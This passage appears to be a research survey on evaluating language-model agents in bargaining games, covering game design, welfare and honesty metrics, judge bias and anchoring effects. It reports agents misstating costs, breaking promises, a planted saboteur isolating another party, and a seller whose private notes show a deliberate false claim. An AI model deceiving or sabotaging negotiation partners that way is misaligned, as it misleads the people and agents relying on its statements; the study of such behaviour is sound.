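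*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by drawing each agent's values separately, from 0 to 10 per unit, with no fixed total. Knowing one agent's values therefore doesn't help predict the other's. But the same pool may be worth 70 points to one agent and 15 to the other, so the experimenters had to rescale the payoffs before comparing them.

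The designer can also hide from an agent what the goods are worth to it. In each round of Trust-and-Split, two agents exchange messages and then each claims some of ten coins. Each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other agent values each coin at 1. An agent holding rock doesn't know what the coins are worth to it until it learns whether the other holds paper or scissors, so both agents have a strong reason to talk. An agent that lies about its hand misleads the other about both agents' valuations, whereas a seller that lies about its cost misleads the buyer only about the seller. The game doesn't cover the more common situation in which a negotiator knows its own interests and must decide how much of them to reveal.

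Making all the values public provides a control. Piche and colleagues did this in Split No-Comm, a game in which two agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. If an agent claims items that it knows are worth more to the other agent, neither ignorance of the other's values nor a false message can explain the claim.

That game follows a version in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the paper that introduced Advantage Alignment, a training method that rewards helping the other agent after good treatment and harming it after bad treatment. The experimenters made the values public for another reason. Their method uses an estimate of the opponent's expected return during training, which would have given it an unfair advantage over the method they compared it with if the values had been hidden. A value left out of an agent's prompt may therefore still reach that agent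 through the training procedure. Piche and colleagues' training also uses information about both agents' rewards, but each trained agent sees only its own private observations during play.

Instructions about secrecy also matter. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise for teaching negotiation in which six parties discuss a project such as an airport. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and the party funding it. About 55 of the 720 deals pass. After 24 turns of discussion, the proposer makes a final offer.

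The rules of this game forbid agents to disclose their scores, and the experimenters count any mention of a score or a minimum as a leak. An agent that withholds its numbers is following instructions, so its silence is not evidence of whether it would have disclosed them given the choice. The game is better suited to studying what one bad actor can do to a group. In one variant, a party earns more from no deal than from any deal, and is told to isolate another party by backing deals that party will oppose. This tactic requires at least three agents, because the bad actor needs someone to turn against the victim.

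The game also requires substantial arithmetic and planning. When all the agents were cooperative, GPT-4's rate of successful final deals ranged from 15% to 81%, depending on which reasoning steps it was prompted to take. A failed deal may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's willingness to compromise.

### Binding offers and free talk

Agents can bargain through formal offers, free messages or both. Cao and colleagues compared all the combinations, using small neural networks that started without any language. Two agents divided up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. They took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, which then became binding. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

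The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposed division. The linguistic channel let them exchange nonbinding strings of symbols that initially had no meaning. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals, and an accepted proposal still determined the payoffs, but the receiving agent couldn't see what it was accepting. Each selfish agent earned only its own payoff, while each prosocial agent earned the sum of both payoffs.

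The table shows the average share of the maximum joint payoff that each pair achieved. The first selfish result is instead the range covering the middle half of games.

| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 81–95% | 93% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Both | 87% | 92% |
| Neither | 77% | 95% |

The selfish agents did learn to negotiate through proposals. In one game there were five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. After some haggling, B proposed to keep four peppers and one cherry. This would give B 35 points and A 37, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77. Both agents had started by asking for more.

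With symbols alone, the selfish agents did no better than with no communication. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and they demanded everything in their hidden proposals, so the whole pool went to one agent or the other. Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the agents' hidden values from the messages. For selfish pairs, it was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, barely above its 20% accuracy without messages. For prosocial pairs, it was right 26% of the time for the first agent and 81% for the second. The second agent used its messages to share its values, and the first compared them with its own.

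Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that agents must be cooperative for a language to emerge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, cited their finding alongside a similar failure of cheap talk among self-interested agents in other social dilemmas. But the prosocial agents had already reached 95% without communicating, so communication could help them only slightly, and the rules of the game could have caused the selfish agents' failure.

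Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, used the same negotiation game and found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. With a slight modification to the game, competitive agents did learn to communicate. In a simpler game with one sender and one receiver, agents communicated more as their interests became more aligned, and standard learning methods were enough for them to learn to communicate even when those interests partly conflicted. This fits Crawford and Sobel's theory, in which a smaller conflict of interest supports more informative talk. The 2018 result is therefore better read as a finding about one set of rules than as proof that selfish agents can't learn to communicate.

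Language models already share a language, so they don't have to establish what symbols mean. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared pairs of language models that talked with pairs that submitted their allocations in silence. In the competitive condition, talk raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% and the share of rounds that reached the best joint result from 7.5% to 33.0%. But a round failed if the two agents together asked for more than the supply, and talk raised the share of rounds that avoided this from 21.8% to 69.5%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from agreeing on compatible claims, which agents can do without revealing anything about their values. A third condition, in which agents exchange proposed allocations but no other messages, would help separate the effect of coordination from that of disclosure.

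One practical design lets agents write freely but requires a separate, fixed format for anything binding. NegotiationArena does this with labelled fields for the agent's reasoning, its message, its proposed trade and its acceptance. The platform removes the reasoning before passing the turn to the other agent. The experimenter can compare what an agent wrote privately, what it told the other agent and what it offered. The separate fields also prevent a promise in the message from accidentally binding the agent.

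A strict format causes errors of its own, because NegotiationArena stops a game if an agent departs from the format. The wording of the task can also cause mistakes that look like strategy. In about a fifth of its sales, GPT-3.5 read a production cost of 40 as an instruction to sell for exactly 40, which would look generous to anyone who saw only the price.

### Taking turns or claiming at once

When agents take turns, a known deadline gives power to whoever makes the last offer. Cao and colleagues first allowed exactly ten turns. The first agent could wait until the ninth turn and make a lopsided offer, and the other agent had to accept it or get nothing. To prevent this, they drew the number of turns at random, between 4 and 10 with an average of about 7, and didn't tell the agents what it was.

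The order of moves also matters well before the deadline. In NegotiationArena's sales, the seller always opens, and higher opening prices tended to go with higher final prices (rank correlation 0.72). In the resource exchange, the second mover had the advantage. GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, but Claude 2.1 won 72% when the order was reversed. With only one order tested, either model could have looked like the better negotiator. Bianchi and colleagues therefore ran every pairing both ways, and Trust-and-Split alternates which agent speaks first.

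Bianchi and colleagues also found a problem with famous games, which is that a model may already know the textbook answer. In the classic ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. GPT-4 accepted almost any offer above zero, which is the textbook answer for a player that cares only about money, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. In a three-turn version, the player facing the final offer had the same choice, but GPT-4 now refused more often when the offer was less fair. It had probably learned the textbook answer without the reasoning behind it. Piche and colleagues guarded against this in another of their games, the prisoner's dilemma, by leaving out its name and calling the moves A and B.

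Alternatively, both agents can commit at the same time, so that neither can react to the other's claim. Whether an agent can then gain by breaking a promise depends on how the game treats conflicting claims. In Deal or No Deal, an agent could promise the hats to the other player and then claim them itself, but the claims would conflict and both agents would score zero. Trust-and-Split divides the coins in proportion to the two claims, with no agreement needed, so an agent can profit by promising to leave the coins to the other and then claiming them all. This makes Trust-and-Split a much better test of whether agents break their promises.

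However, such a rule takes away the option of refusing a bad deal, which people use readily. The strongest negotiator that Lewis and colleagues built reached agreement in 94.4% of games against a model trained to imitate people, but in only 57.2% against people. People negotiating with each other agreed in 80.1% of games. The model tended to repeat the same demand in slightly different words, and many people preferred zero points to giving in. If agents only submit claims and the rules always produce a division, an agent can press its demands without risking the deal. Other agents can then punish greed only by claiming more in return, either at once or in a later round.

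### Meeting again and learning the truth

If two agents meet only once, a liar has already benefited before the other agent can respond. Cao and colleagues suspected that this was part of the reason their selfish agents never learned to talk. They argued that in a repeated game, a listener could punish an agent whose proposals didn't match its words, which would make messages more believable.

For this to work, agents have to recognise each other or at least keep a record of what happened. Recognition can protect honest agents, but it can also help selfish agents exploit generous ones. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten others, some of them prosocial. When only one of the ten was prosocial, a selfish agent that moved first and used proposals earned 81% of its greatest possible payoff from that partner. The figure rose to 96% when the agents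 carried name tags, because the selfish agent had learned which partner was generous.

Repeated play doesn't by itself reveal who lied. A buyer who pays 65 for the chair because the seller claimed it cost 60 may trade with that seller for years without learning that it cost 40. Trust-and-Split solves this by showing both agents' hands and claims after every round. Each agent can then check whether the other told the truth about its hand and whether it took coins that were worth more to its partner. An agent can respond to a lie or a greedy claim in the next round, and return to cooperation when the other does.

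Without such a rule, agents can still notice suspicious patterns. If costs are spread evenly between 20 and 100, an honest seller will report a cost above 60 about half the time, and has only about a 1% chance of doing so in at least nine of ten sales. A buyer that knows the range and remembers that many high claims could conclude that the seller is probably lying, but couldn't tell which claims were false. It would also need ten sales to get that far, whereas Trust-and-Split reveals a lie about a hand after one round.

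A designer can also reveal the seller's true cost only some of the time. Suppose a seller earns an extra 10 by lying about its cost, and a buyer that discovers the lie takes back 15 over later sales. If the designer always publishes the true cost, the seller loses 5 by lying. If the designer publishes it after only one sale in five, the expected punishment is 3, and the seller gains 7 on average by lying. The same seller might be honest in the first game and lie in the second without valuing honesty any less, so honest play under full revelation can come from caution alone. To test for this, an experimenter can run the same agents with revelation switched off and tell them it is off.

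The last round raises a similar problem. If the agents know which round is last, a selfish agent has no reason to be honest in it, because no one can punish it afterward. Drawing the number of rounds at random keeps the agents from knowing when that round has come. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length. A designer who wants to study the final round still has to tell the agents when it comes.

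In most real bargaining, the two sides don't learn each other's true valuations afterwards. Someone who sells a house doesn't reveal the lowest price they would have taken, and may never have written it down. Production costs leave invoices, but the buyer rarely sees them. Negotiators sometimes discover a lie through an audit or another customer, but usually late and with room for dispute. Strategies that work well in Trust-and-Split may therefore do much worse when agents can't be sure whether they were cheated.

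*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a setting closer to ordinary business relationships. Several language-model agents, one of which may be a covert adversary, negotiate repeatedly and rate each other's behaviour after each game. The ratings carry over to the next game, and the experimenters compare three ways of producing them: a statistical formula applied to the agents' feedback, a score on five fixed behaviours, and a free judgment by the model. Agents in this setting can misjudge an honest partner or miss a careful liar, mistakes that perfect revelation makes nearly impossible.

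### The main game forms compared

| Game form | What it measures well | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, separate ranges | How agents split the gain; false claims about costs and limits | One fixed price suits every pair, so a high deal rate says little about disclosure |
| Sale, overlapping ranges | Whether talk rescues deals that private information would block | Some pairs have nothing to gain, so each needs its own benchmark |
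| Deal or No Deal | Finding the better division; feigned interest in worthless items | A score of zero can mean hard bargaining or simple confusion |
| Resource exchange (NegotiationArena) | Making and answering trade offers | If all units count equally, no trade helps both sides |
| Multi-turn ultimatum (NegotiationArena) | Responses to unfair offers and deadlines | No private values; models may know the classic version |
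| Six-party scorable game | Coalitions, sabotage and keeping secrets | Agents may not disclose scores; results depend heavily on the prompt |
| Split No-Comm | Greed when both agents know all the values | No messages, so it can't test honesty |
| Trust-and-Split | Honest disclosure, broken promises and retaliation | Lies always come to light, and nobody can refuse a deal |

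## Scoring honesty, cooperation and exploitation

After the games, an experimenter has the deals, the messages and the true values. It makes sense to score outcomes first, because that takes only simple arithmetic on prices and values. Scoring honesty requires interpreting the messages, and measuring exploitability requires more games against new opponents.

### Deals, welfare and shares

The deal rate, which is agreements divided by games, counts bad agreements as successes. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?*, the seller had a cost of 35 and the buyer valued the item at 41.4. The buyer, an instance of Claude Sonnet 5, accepted a price of 55, which would have left it 13.6 worse off than with no deal. The experimenters' software blocked the sale and recorded a failure, but without that check it would have recorded a deal. Liang and Xu count loss-making agreements separately, and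 their weakest models accepted such agreements in 19.2% of negotiations.

Researchers usually report welfare as a fraction of the largest total gain available. In a single sale, every deal scores 1. Even the blocked sale would have scored 1, because the seller's gain of 20 and the buyer's loss of 13.6 add up to the full surplus of 6.4. The fraction is more informative with several goods, but a mediocre result can still look respectable. Sharing the book and the lamp equally gives 10 of a possible 15, or 67%, without any disclosure. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring from a starting level:

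(welfare − starting level) / (maximum welfare − starting level)

If the starting level is the equal split, that split scores 0 and the best division scores 1. *Who Should Know What?* uses the same formula, with the no-trade outcome as the starting level.

The score also depends on how results are averaged. Suppose a pair with a surplus of 60 trades and a pair with a surplus of 6 doesn't. Their scores average 50%, but together they captured 91% of the available gains. To account for delay, an evaluator can also discount each gain for every extra round. At 10% a round, the gain of 30 from the chair sale shrinks to 24.3 if the agents agree in the third round. Liang and Xu treat such discounts as a stress test, not as an estimate of the actual loss from delay. Their agents captured 95.4% of the ideal surplus before discounting.

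The seller's share of the surplus is (p − c)/(v − c), and the buyer gets the rest. At a price of 65 for the chair, the seller's share is 83%. Averaging shares over different roles can make very uneven results look fair. In *Who Should Know What?*, when both agents knew both values and could exchange only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus if they moved first and 0.4% if they moved second, for an average of 49%.

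In self-play, this averaging removes all information about the split. Whatever the price, the two copies' shares add up to 1, so the average per agent is exactly half the deal rate. Miceli-Barone and colleagues plotted this average against honesty for five models. The averages were all close to 0.5 and within 0.01 of each other, while the honesty scores ranged from 1.11 to 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 4. They call 0.5 the fair-split point, but a model whose sellers always took 90% would also have averaged 0.5. The plot therefore can't show whether the less honest models bargained more fairly, or whether lying won agents a larger share.

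The normalised Nash product, 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², does depend on the split, but it combines fairness and agreement in one score. A pair that always trades with about 85% going to one side averages 0.5, and so does a pair that splits evenly in half its games and fails to agree in the rest. An evaluator should therefore also report the deal rate and the average score among completed deals. In one four-message comparison in *Who Should Know What?*, full information raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 70% to 93.3% but lowered its average among deals from 0.84 to 0.24. The score can also become a large negative number when the price is outside the range between cost and value. The blocked sale at 55 would have scored −26.6, which would lower the average over 30 games to 0.08 even if the other 29 were perfectly even deals.

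For divisions of several items, *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports how many deals are Pareto optimal and how many are envy-free. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other division would help one agent without hurting the other, and envy-free if neither agent would rather have the other's items. A division can pass one of these tests and still be poor. Giving A both the book and the lamp is Pareto optimal even though B gets nothing, and sharing both equally is envy-free even though it wastes a third of the value. Scores also depend on which games the evaluator picks. In the Deal or No Deal data that Hua and colleagues used, people agreed in 54% of games when their values were nearly the same and in about 74% when the values differed more.

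### From the best offer to the final deal

An outcome may be poor because neither agent proposed a good deal, or because one did and the other rejected it. To separate these cases, *Who Should Know What?* scores every proposal that would leave neither agent worse off than no deal. The highest of these scores is the candidate quality, Q. The score of the final outcome is the realised performance, W. The difference between them is the realisation gap, L, so W = Q − L.

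Suppose the buyer of the chair offers 55, the seller rejects the offer, and they later trade at 65. On the Nash score, Q is 1, W is 0.56 and L is 0.44. If the best price anyone had proposed was 65, Q would be 0.56 and L would be 0.

When agents haggle over a price, routine concessions can produce a high Q. A seller coming down from 68 and a buyer coming up from 42 will probably propose something near 55 at some point, and longer negotiations give them more chances. Q is more informative when agents have to discover which items to exchange. In the study's auctions, it measures something even weaker, because it counts the gains from every profitable buyer-seller pair matched by ranking bids and asks, even if the buyer bids less than the seller asks.

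The study also counts extractive counteroffers, which increase the proposer's gain while reducing both the other agent's gain and the total. If B proposes that A take the book and B the lamp, a reply in which A also asks for half the lamp is extractive. Counting these replies measures exploitation without requiring a judgement about honesty. However, no counteroffer can be extractive in a single sale, because the price never changes the total. The count also rises with the number of turns, and GPT-6 Luna made more extractive counteroffers under full information yet reached higher total gains.

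### Playing every agent against every other

An evaluator needs to vary the partner to see whether an agent cooperates only with partners that deserve it. The table below covers ten rounds of the book-and-lamp game. The cooperative agent always claims only the item it values more, and the greedy agent always claims both. The reciprocal agent cooperates in the first round, then copies what its partner did in the previous round. Each figure is the row agent's mean payoff per round against the column agent, averaged over both roles.

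| | Cooperative | Greedy | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 7.50 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| **Greedy** | 8.75 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| **Reciprocal** | 7.50 | 4.88 | 7.50 |

Self-play fills in only the main diagonal of the payoff table, where the cooperative and reciprocal agents both score 7.5. The greedy column shows the difference between them, because a greedy opponent halves the cooperative agent's payoff but reduces the reciprocal agent's much less.

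Piche and colleagues tested their agents with a table of this kind. For Trust-and-Split, they trained the cooperative opponents on the sum of both payoffs and the greedy ones on their own payoff. Each cell averages 256 games for each of eight training runs, but agents met only opponents from the same-numbered run, which covers eight of the 64 possible pairings. When an Advantage Alignment agent played "itself", its opponent came from the same run, so the two could have relied on habits they had learned together. Pairing agents across runs would test whether they also cooperate with partners trained separately by the same method.

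The table should also include partners of different strengths. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. It reports that as models became more capable, joint efficiency rose and stronger agents extracted more from weaker ones. Partners need not be language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people, language models and statistical models in the same chip-trading game.

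### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

A table contains only the opponents that somebody thought of including. A stricter test is to freeze the agent, so that it no longer learns, and train a fresh agent against it for profit alone. The frozen agent's exploitability is then

payoff against a cooperative partner of its own kind − payoff against the trained opponent.

The newcomer does best against the reciprocal agent by cooperating for nine rounds and claiming both items in the tenth. The reciprocal agent then averages 7.125 instead of 7.5, so its exploitability is 0.375 per round. The cooperative agent's exploitability is 3.75 per round, because the newcomer can claim both items in every round.

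The greedy agent, however, has an exploitability of zero, because it earns 5 against its own copy and no opponent can push it below that. Low exploitability is therefore a good result only if the agent also does well with cooperative partners, so an evaluator should report both results together.

The result is also only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, since a newcomer that finds no weakness may have trained too briefly or started badly. It helps to run several newcomers and to train one against an agent with a known weakness, such as the cooperative agent here. If the newcomer can't exploit that agent, its failure against others is weak evidence that they are hard to exploit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran such experiments, training a buyer against a fixed seller and a seller against a fixed buyer. A later section covers what their agents learned.

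### The choice of agent as a game

The payoff table can also show which agents people would have reason to use. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, calls this an empirical meta-game. It treats each language model as a "meta-strategy" that turns a description of a bargaining problem into a way of negotiating. It estimates how well the models do against each other when dividing items, then looks for equilibria in the choice of model.

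In the book-and-lamp table, if only the cooperative and greedy agents are available, each player does better by choosing the greedy one. Adding the reciprocal agent creates a second equilibrium, because against a reciprocal opponent a greedy agent earns 5.38 and a reciprocal one earns 7.5. Against a mix of greedy and reciprocal opponents, the reciprocal agent is the better choice as long as more than about one opponent in 18 is reciprocal. This threshold is more useful than a ranking by average score, which depends on how many opponents of each kind the evaluator happened to include.

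The equilibria still depend on the list of agents. An agent that reciprocates for nine rounds and claims everything in the tenth earns 7.625 against the reciprocal agent, so if the evaluator adds it, universal reciprocity is no longer an equilibrium. It therefore makes sense to add agents trained to exploit those already in the table. A small sampling error could also remove the all-greedy equilibrium, because the greedy agent outscores the reciprocal one by only about 0.12 against greedy opponents.

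### Scoring what agents say

The most direct honesty score is the gap between the stated and the true value, divided by the surplus. A seller that claims a cost of 60 when the true cost is 40 overstates it by 20, or 67% of the surplus in the chair sale. The score can be computed only when the agent states a figure, so the results depend on whether the evaluator divides by the number of claims or the number of games. Suppose one agent names its cost in 10 of 100 games and lies in 9 of them, while another names it in 90 games and lies in 30. The first agent lies in a larger share of its claims (90% against 33%), but the second lies in more games.

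Many false claims contain no figure that can be checked. In a sale of bread described by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the seller's true limit was $1.32. When the buyer offered $1.50, the seller replied that this barely covered the flour and the time. Later it said it couldn't go below $2.30. A program that looks for stated limits would catch only the second claim.

They therefore had GPT-5.2 read each conversation, along with the true limits, and rate the agents' honesty from 0 to 4. A second scale measures credulity. An agent scores 0 if it ignores or questions everything it hears, 2 if it weighs claims critically, and 4 if it trusts the other side even against its own interest. Averages on these scales are hard to interpret because different behaviors can produce the same number. An agent that always withholds information without lying averages 2 for honesty, and so does one that lies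 outright in half its games and reveals everything in the other half. The share of games at each score would distinguish these two agents.

The prices can also influence the honesty rating. In one example, the seller of a bag of salt would accept $4.52 and the buyer would pay up to $6.17. Before training, the seller offered "a fair price" and asked for $5.50, and the judge gave it a 2. After training for profit, the seller wrote much the same message but asked for $7.00, and the judge gave it a 0. The lower score could be due to a lie in the second and final round, or to the price alone. If the judge treats aggressive offers as dishonest, training for profit will appear to reduce honesty even when the messages haven't changed. An evaluator can check for this by having the judge rate the same messages with the offers hidden.

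An untrained agent's scores provide another check. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used one of their two methods to train the buyer alone, the seller's honesty score also fell, by 0.10 and 0.12 in two of the conditions. The trained buyer's score fell by about 0.36 in the condition it had trained on. The seller may have bluffed more because the buyer was tougher, or the judge may have rated the whole conversation more harshly. The researchers treat the results from their other method, GRPO, as cleaner evidence because the untrained seller's scores changed less.

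The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models being scored. Its own honesty score was about 1.36, level with GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, while the two Claude models scored 1.23 and 1.11. A judge may give higher scores to writing in its own style, although the score for Qwen, which comes from a different developer, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. It would be better to use a judge that isn't one of the models being scored, and to have people rate a sample of the conversations without knowing which model wrote them.

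The human ratings also show how often the judge is wrong. Suppose an automatic classifier flags 90% of lies but also 10% of honest messages. If an agent lies in 5% of its messages, the classifier flags 14%, and most of the flagged messages are honest. With a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the evaluator can estimate the true rate as

(flagged rate − f) / (d − f).

Here the correction gives (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. It fails if f differs between agents, for example because one writes in a pushier style. Without human ratings, d and f are unknown, and a difference of a few points between two agents may come from classifier errors.

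Private reasoning can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. In one example from *Who Should Know What?*, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told the buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In its private notes, the seller had calculated that 25 would earn a profit of 2.6 and concluded that it should push higher, so the false message was not an arithmetic error. The buyer then reasoned in its own notes that the seller's cost was probably above 25, and the two failed to agree although the surplus was 4.2. *Who Should Know What?* does not claim that the example proves deceptive intent or that the false message caused the failure.

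Such notes don't always match what the agent does. The buyer that accepted a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 had written that it should reject the offer. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of that study's negotiations, and in 11 of them it had written in its notes that it should reject. Notes that contradict a message are good evidence of a lie, but an agent may still have been dishonest if its notes show no sign of deception.

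Credulity is easier to test by experiment than by rating the tone of a reply, because a polite buyer may sound trusting without changing its offer. The evaluator can replay a conversation with one number changed, such as a seller's claimed cost of 60 instead of 40, and compare the buyer's next offers. If the average offer rises by 8, that is 40% of the change in the claimed cost.

### Scoring what agents infer

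An agent may bargain badly because it misjudges what the other side wants. Hua and colleagues measured this in Deal or No Deal by having each agent keep a list of the valuations the other might have and strike some out as the negotiation went on. They scored the final list in three ways:

- "precision" is 1 if the list contains the true valuation and 0 if it doesn't;
- "recall" is that same 1 or 0 divided by the length of the list;
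- the reduction percentage is the share of the original possibilities that the agent has struck out.

The first two names are swapped from their normal usage, where recall measures finding the right answer and precision measures leaving out wrong ones. If an agent narrows ten possibilities to four and the true one is among them, it scores 1 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second, with a 60% reduction. An agent that narrows the ten to a single wrong answer scores 0 on both measures but has a 90% reduction, so the reduction percentage is misleading by itself.

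With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the three averages were 0.95, 0.38 and 70%. The paper inverts the average recall to estimate that the list held about 2.7 valuations on average, but this method isn't valid. Two correct lists with 1 and 10 entries have an average recall of 0.55, which would give an average length of 1.8 entries when the true average is 5.5. An evaluator should also exclude the valuations that an agent in Deal or No Deal can rule out from its own values before any talk.

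The lists also don't distinguish a remote possibility from a near certainty. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the agent for probabilities and scoring the probability it gave to the true valuation, for instance by taking the negative logarithm. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalty. Evaluators should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because answering could change how the agent plays. They should also score beliefs separately for honest and deceptive opponents. Hua and colleagues note that their updating method assumes a rational opponent and may fail against deception.

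### What to report with every result

Several details can change a result enough that readers need them to interpret it:

- The number of separate training runs, and of games per run. Piche and colleagues played 2,048 games per cell, but these came from eight runs and can't show how a ninth would turn out. For untrained models, the equivalent is repeating the same game. The error margins in *Who Should Know What?* cover differences between markets but not between repeated answers to the same prompt. Hua and colleagues call GPT-4o highly sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but the agreement rates they compare, 57% and 64%, are only three games apart out of 44.
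- Results for each role and each order of moves. When Liang and Xu paired models from different developers and swapped which one was the seller, the division of the surplus shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points.
- The full prompts, the format of replies and the sampling settings. In the same study, allowing only numerical offers raised the buyer's share between two copies of GPT-5-mini from 41.9% to 51.3%.
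- The exact opponents, including whether they were copies of the agent, came from the same training run or had trained specifically to exploit it.
- Every invalid output and what the experimenters did with it. *Who Should Know What?* keeps negotiations with invalid moves in its trading results and checks that the conclusions hold without them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues dropped the few sales at more than five times the buyer's limit as malformed. If training makes such outputs more common, dropping them hides a failure, while keeping them can let a handful of absurd prices determine the average, so readers need both versions.

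## How current models bargain without special training

Two language models with no training in a particular bargaining game usually find a deal when one exists, but they seldom tell the truth about their limits. In groups of five that include a saboteur, some models fail in more than half of the games. The division of the gains varies widely, depending on which agent knows what, who opens, how many messages the rules allow, and which companies' models are playing.

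### The side that knows less gets more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models sell groceries to copies of themselves. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded halfway between the two. Each model played 320 sales, 80 in each of four conditions: both agents knew both price limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew just its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from.

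In every condition, 97.5% to 100% of sales ended in a deal. When both agents knew the same amount, the buyer's average share of the surplus was between 40% and 56%. When only one agent knew both limits, the uninformed agent took most of the surplus with all five models. In theory, the informed agent should take most of it, because it knows the worst price the other will accept. The table gives the uninformed agent's share, counting failed sales as zero, and its informed opponent's honesty score on the 0-to-4 scale.

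| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed seller's share | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 1.09 | 68% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 1.04 | 64% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 1.20 | 62% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 1.13 | 67% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 1.25 | 64% | 1.23 |

A score of 1 means claims were misleading but technically true, so the informed agents misled their opponents and still did worse. A successful lie would have gained them considerably more. For example, if the limits for a kilogram of rice are $1.65 for the seller and $2.55 for the buyer, the averages of their ranges, an even split sets the price at $2.10. If the seller claimed a limit of $2.10, the highest the buyer could believe, and they split the apparent surplus evenly, the price would be about $2.33 and the seller would get three quarters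 of the actual surplus.

The uninformed agents were also fairly trusting, with credulity scores of 2.25 to 2.69, compared with 1.44 to 2.05 when neither agent knew the other's limit. The uninformed side still came out ahead in the payoffs, which contradicts Miceli-Barone and colleagues' argument at one point that this trust led it to make concessions and lose out. Their concluding explanation, which fits the payoffs better, is that the informed agent's claims failed to move the price, while the uninformed agent's opening offer acted as an anchor, pulling later offers toward it.

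### Testing the anchoring explanation

They did not report opening offers by condition, so the anchor is a conjecture, but a simple rule allows a rough check. The rule assumes that an agent that doesn't know the other's limit opens at the far end of the range it was given, that an agent that does know opens exactly at that limit, and that the two then meet halfway. In the rice sale, an uninformed buyer opens at $1.20, the lowest limit any seller could have. An informed seller opens at $2.55, since it knows the buyer won't pay more. They meet at about $1.88, which gives the buyer 75% of the surplus. Averaged over all possible limits, the buyer gets about 77%, provided the seller never sells at a loss. If both agents are informed, they open at $1.65 and $2.55, and if neither is, they open at $1.20 and $3.00. In both cases they meet at $2.10, which splits the surplus evenly.

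This rule reproduces the pattern in all four conditions but overstates its size, most of all when the buyer is an uninformed Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-5.5. The appendix of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' paper contains five dialogues between these untrained models (one abridged), which also fit the rule. The researchers chose the dialogues to illustrate honesty and credulity, so the selection shouldn't favour any particular account of prices.

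| Sale | Opening bid and ask | Halfway between them | Even split of the surplus | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled water | $3.50, $4.75 | $4.13 | $3.96 | $4.10 |
| Rice | $2.30, $2.65 | $2.48 | $2.33 | $2.44 |
| Bread | $1.50, $3.20 | $2.35 | $1.98 | $2.30 |
| Bananas | $1.20, $2.10 | $1.65 | $1.60 | $1.55 |
| Salt | $0.75, $1.55 | $1.15 | $1.17 | $1.08 |

In four of the five negotiations, the final price is closer to the midpoint of the opening offers than to the even split. The buyer of the bottled water knew that the seller would accept $3.03 but opened at $3.50. The seller, which didn't know that the buyer could pay $4.88, asked for $4.75.

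None of this shows anchoring, which would mean that the opening figure changed the other agent's judgement. Two agents that concede at the same pace will also end up halfway between their opening figures, regardless of what either thinks of the other's number. The personas in the prompts may have added to the effect. For example, the rice seller is told to match supermarket prices and make a modest profit, which gives it little encouragement to use what it knows.

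Correlations between opening and final terms can also mislead. In the supply-chain game of Liang and Xu, only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the first and the final quantity was 0.91. But high-demand buyers ask for more and get more, which produces a correlation even without anchoring. Within each group, the correlation was only 0.35 for high-demand buyers and 0.31 for low-demand buyers. The correlation for the payment fell less, from 0.86 to 0.69 for high demand and 0.63 for low, so the opening payment may affect the final one. To test this, an experimenter would have to replace the opening payment with a random one, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how far the other agent's next offers move.

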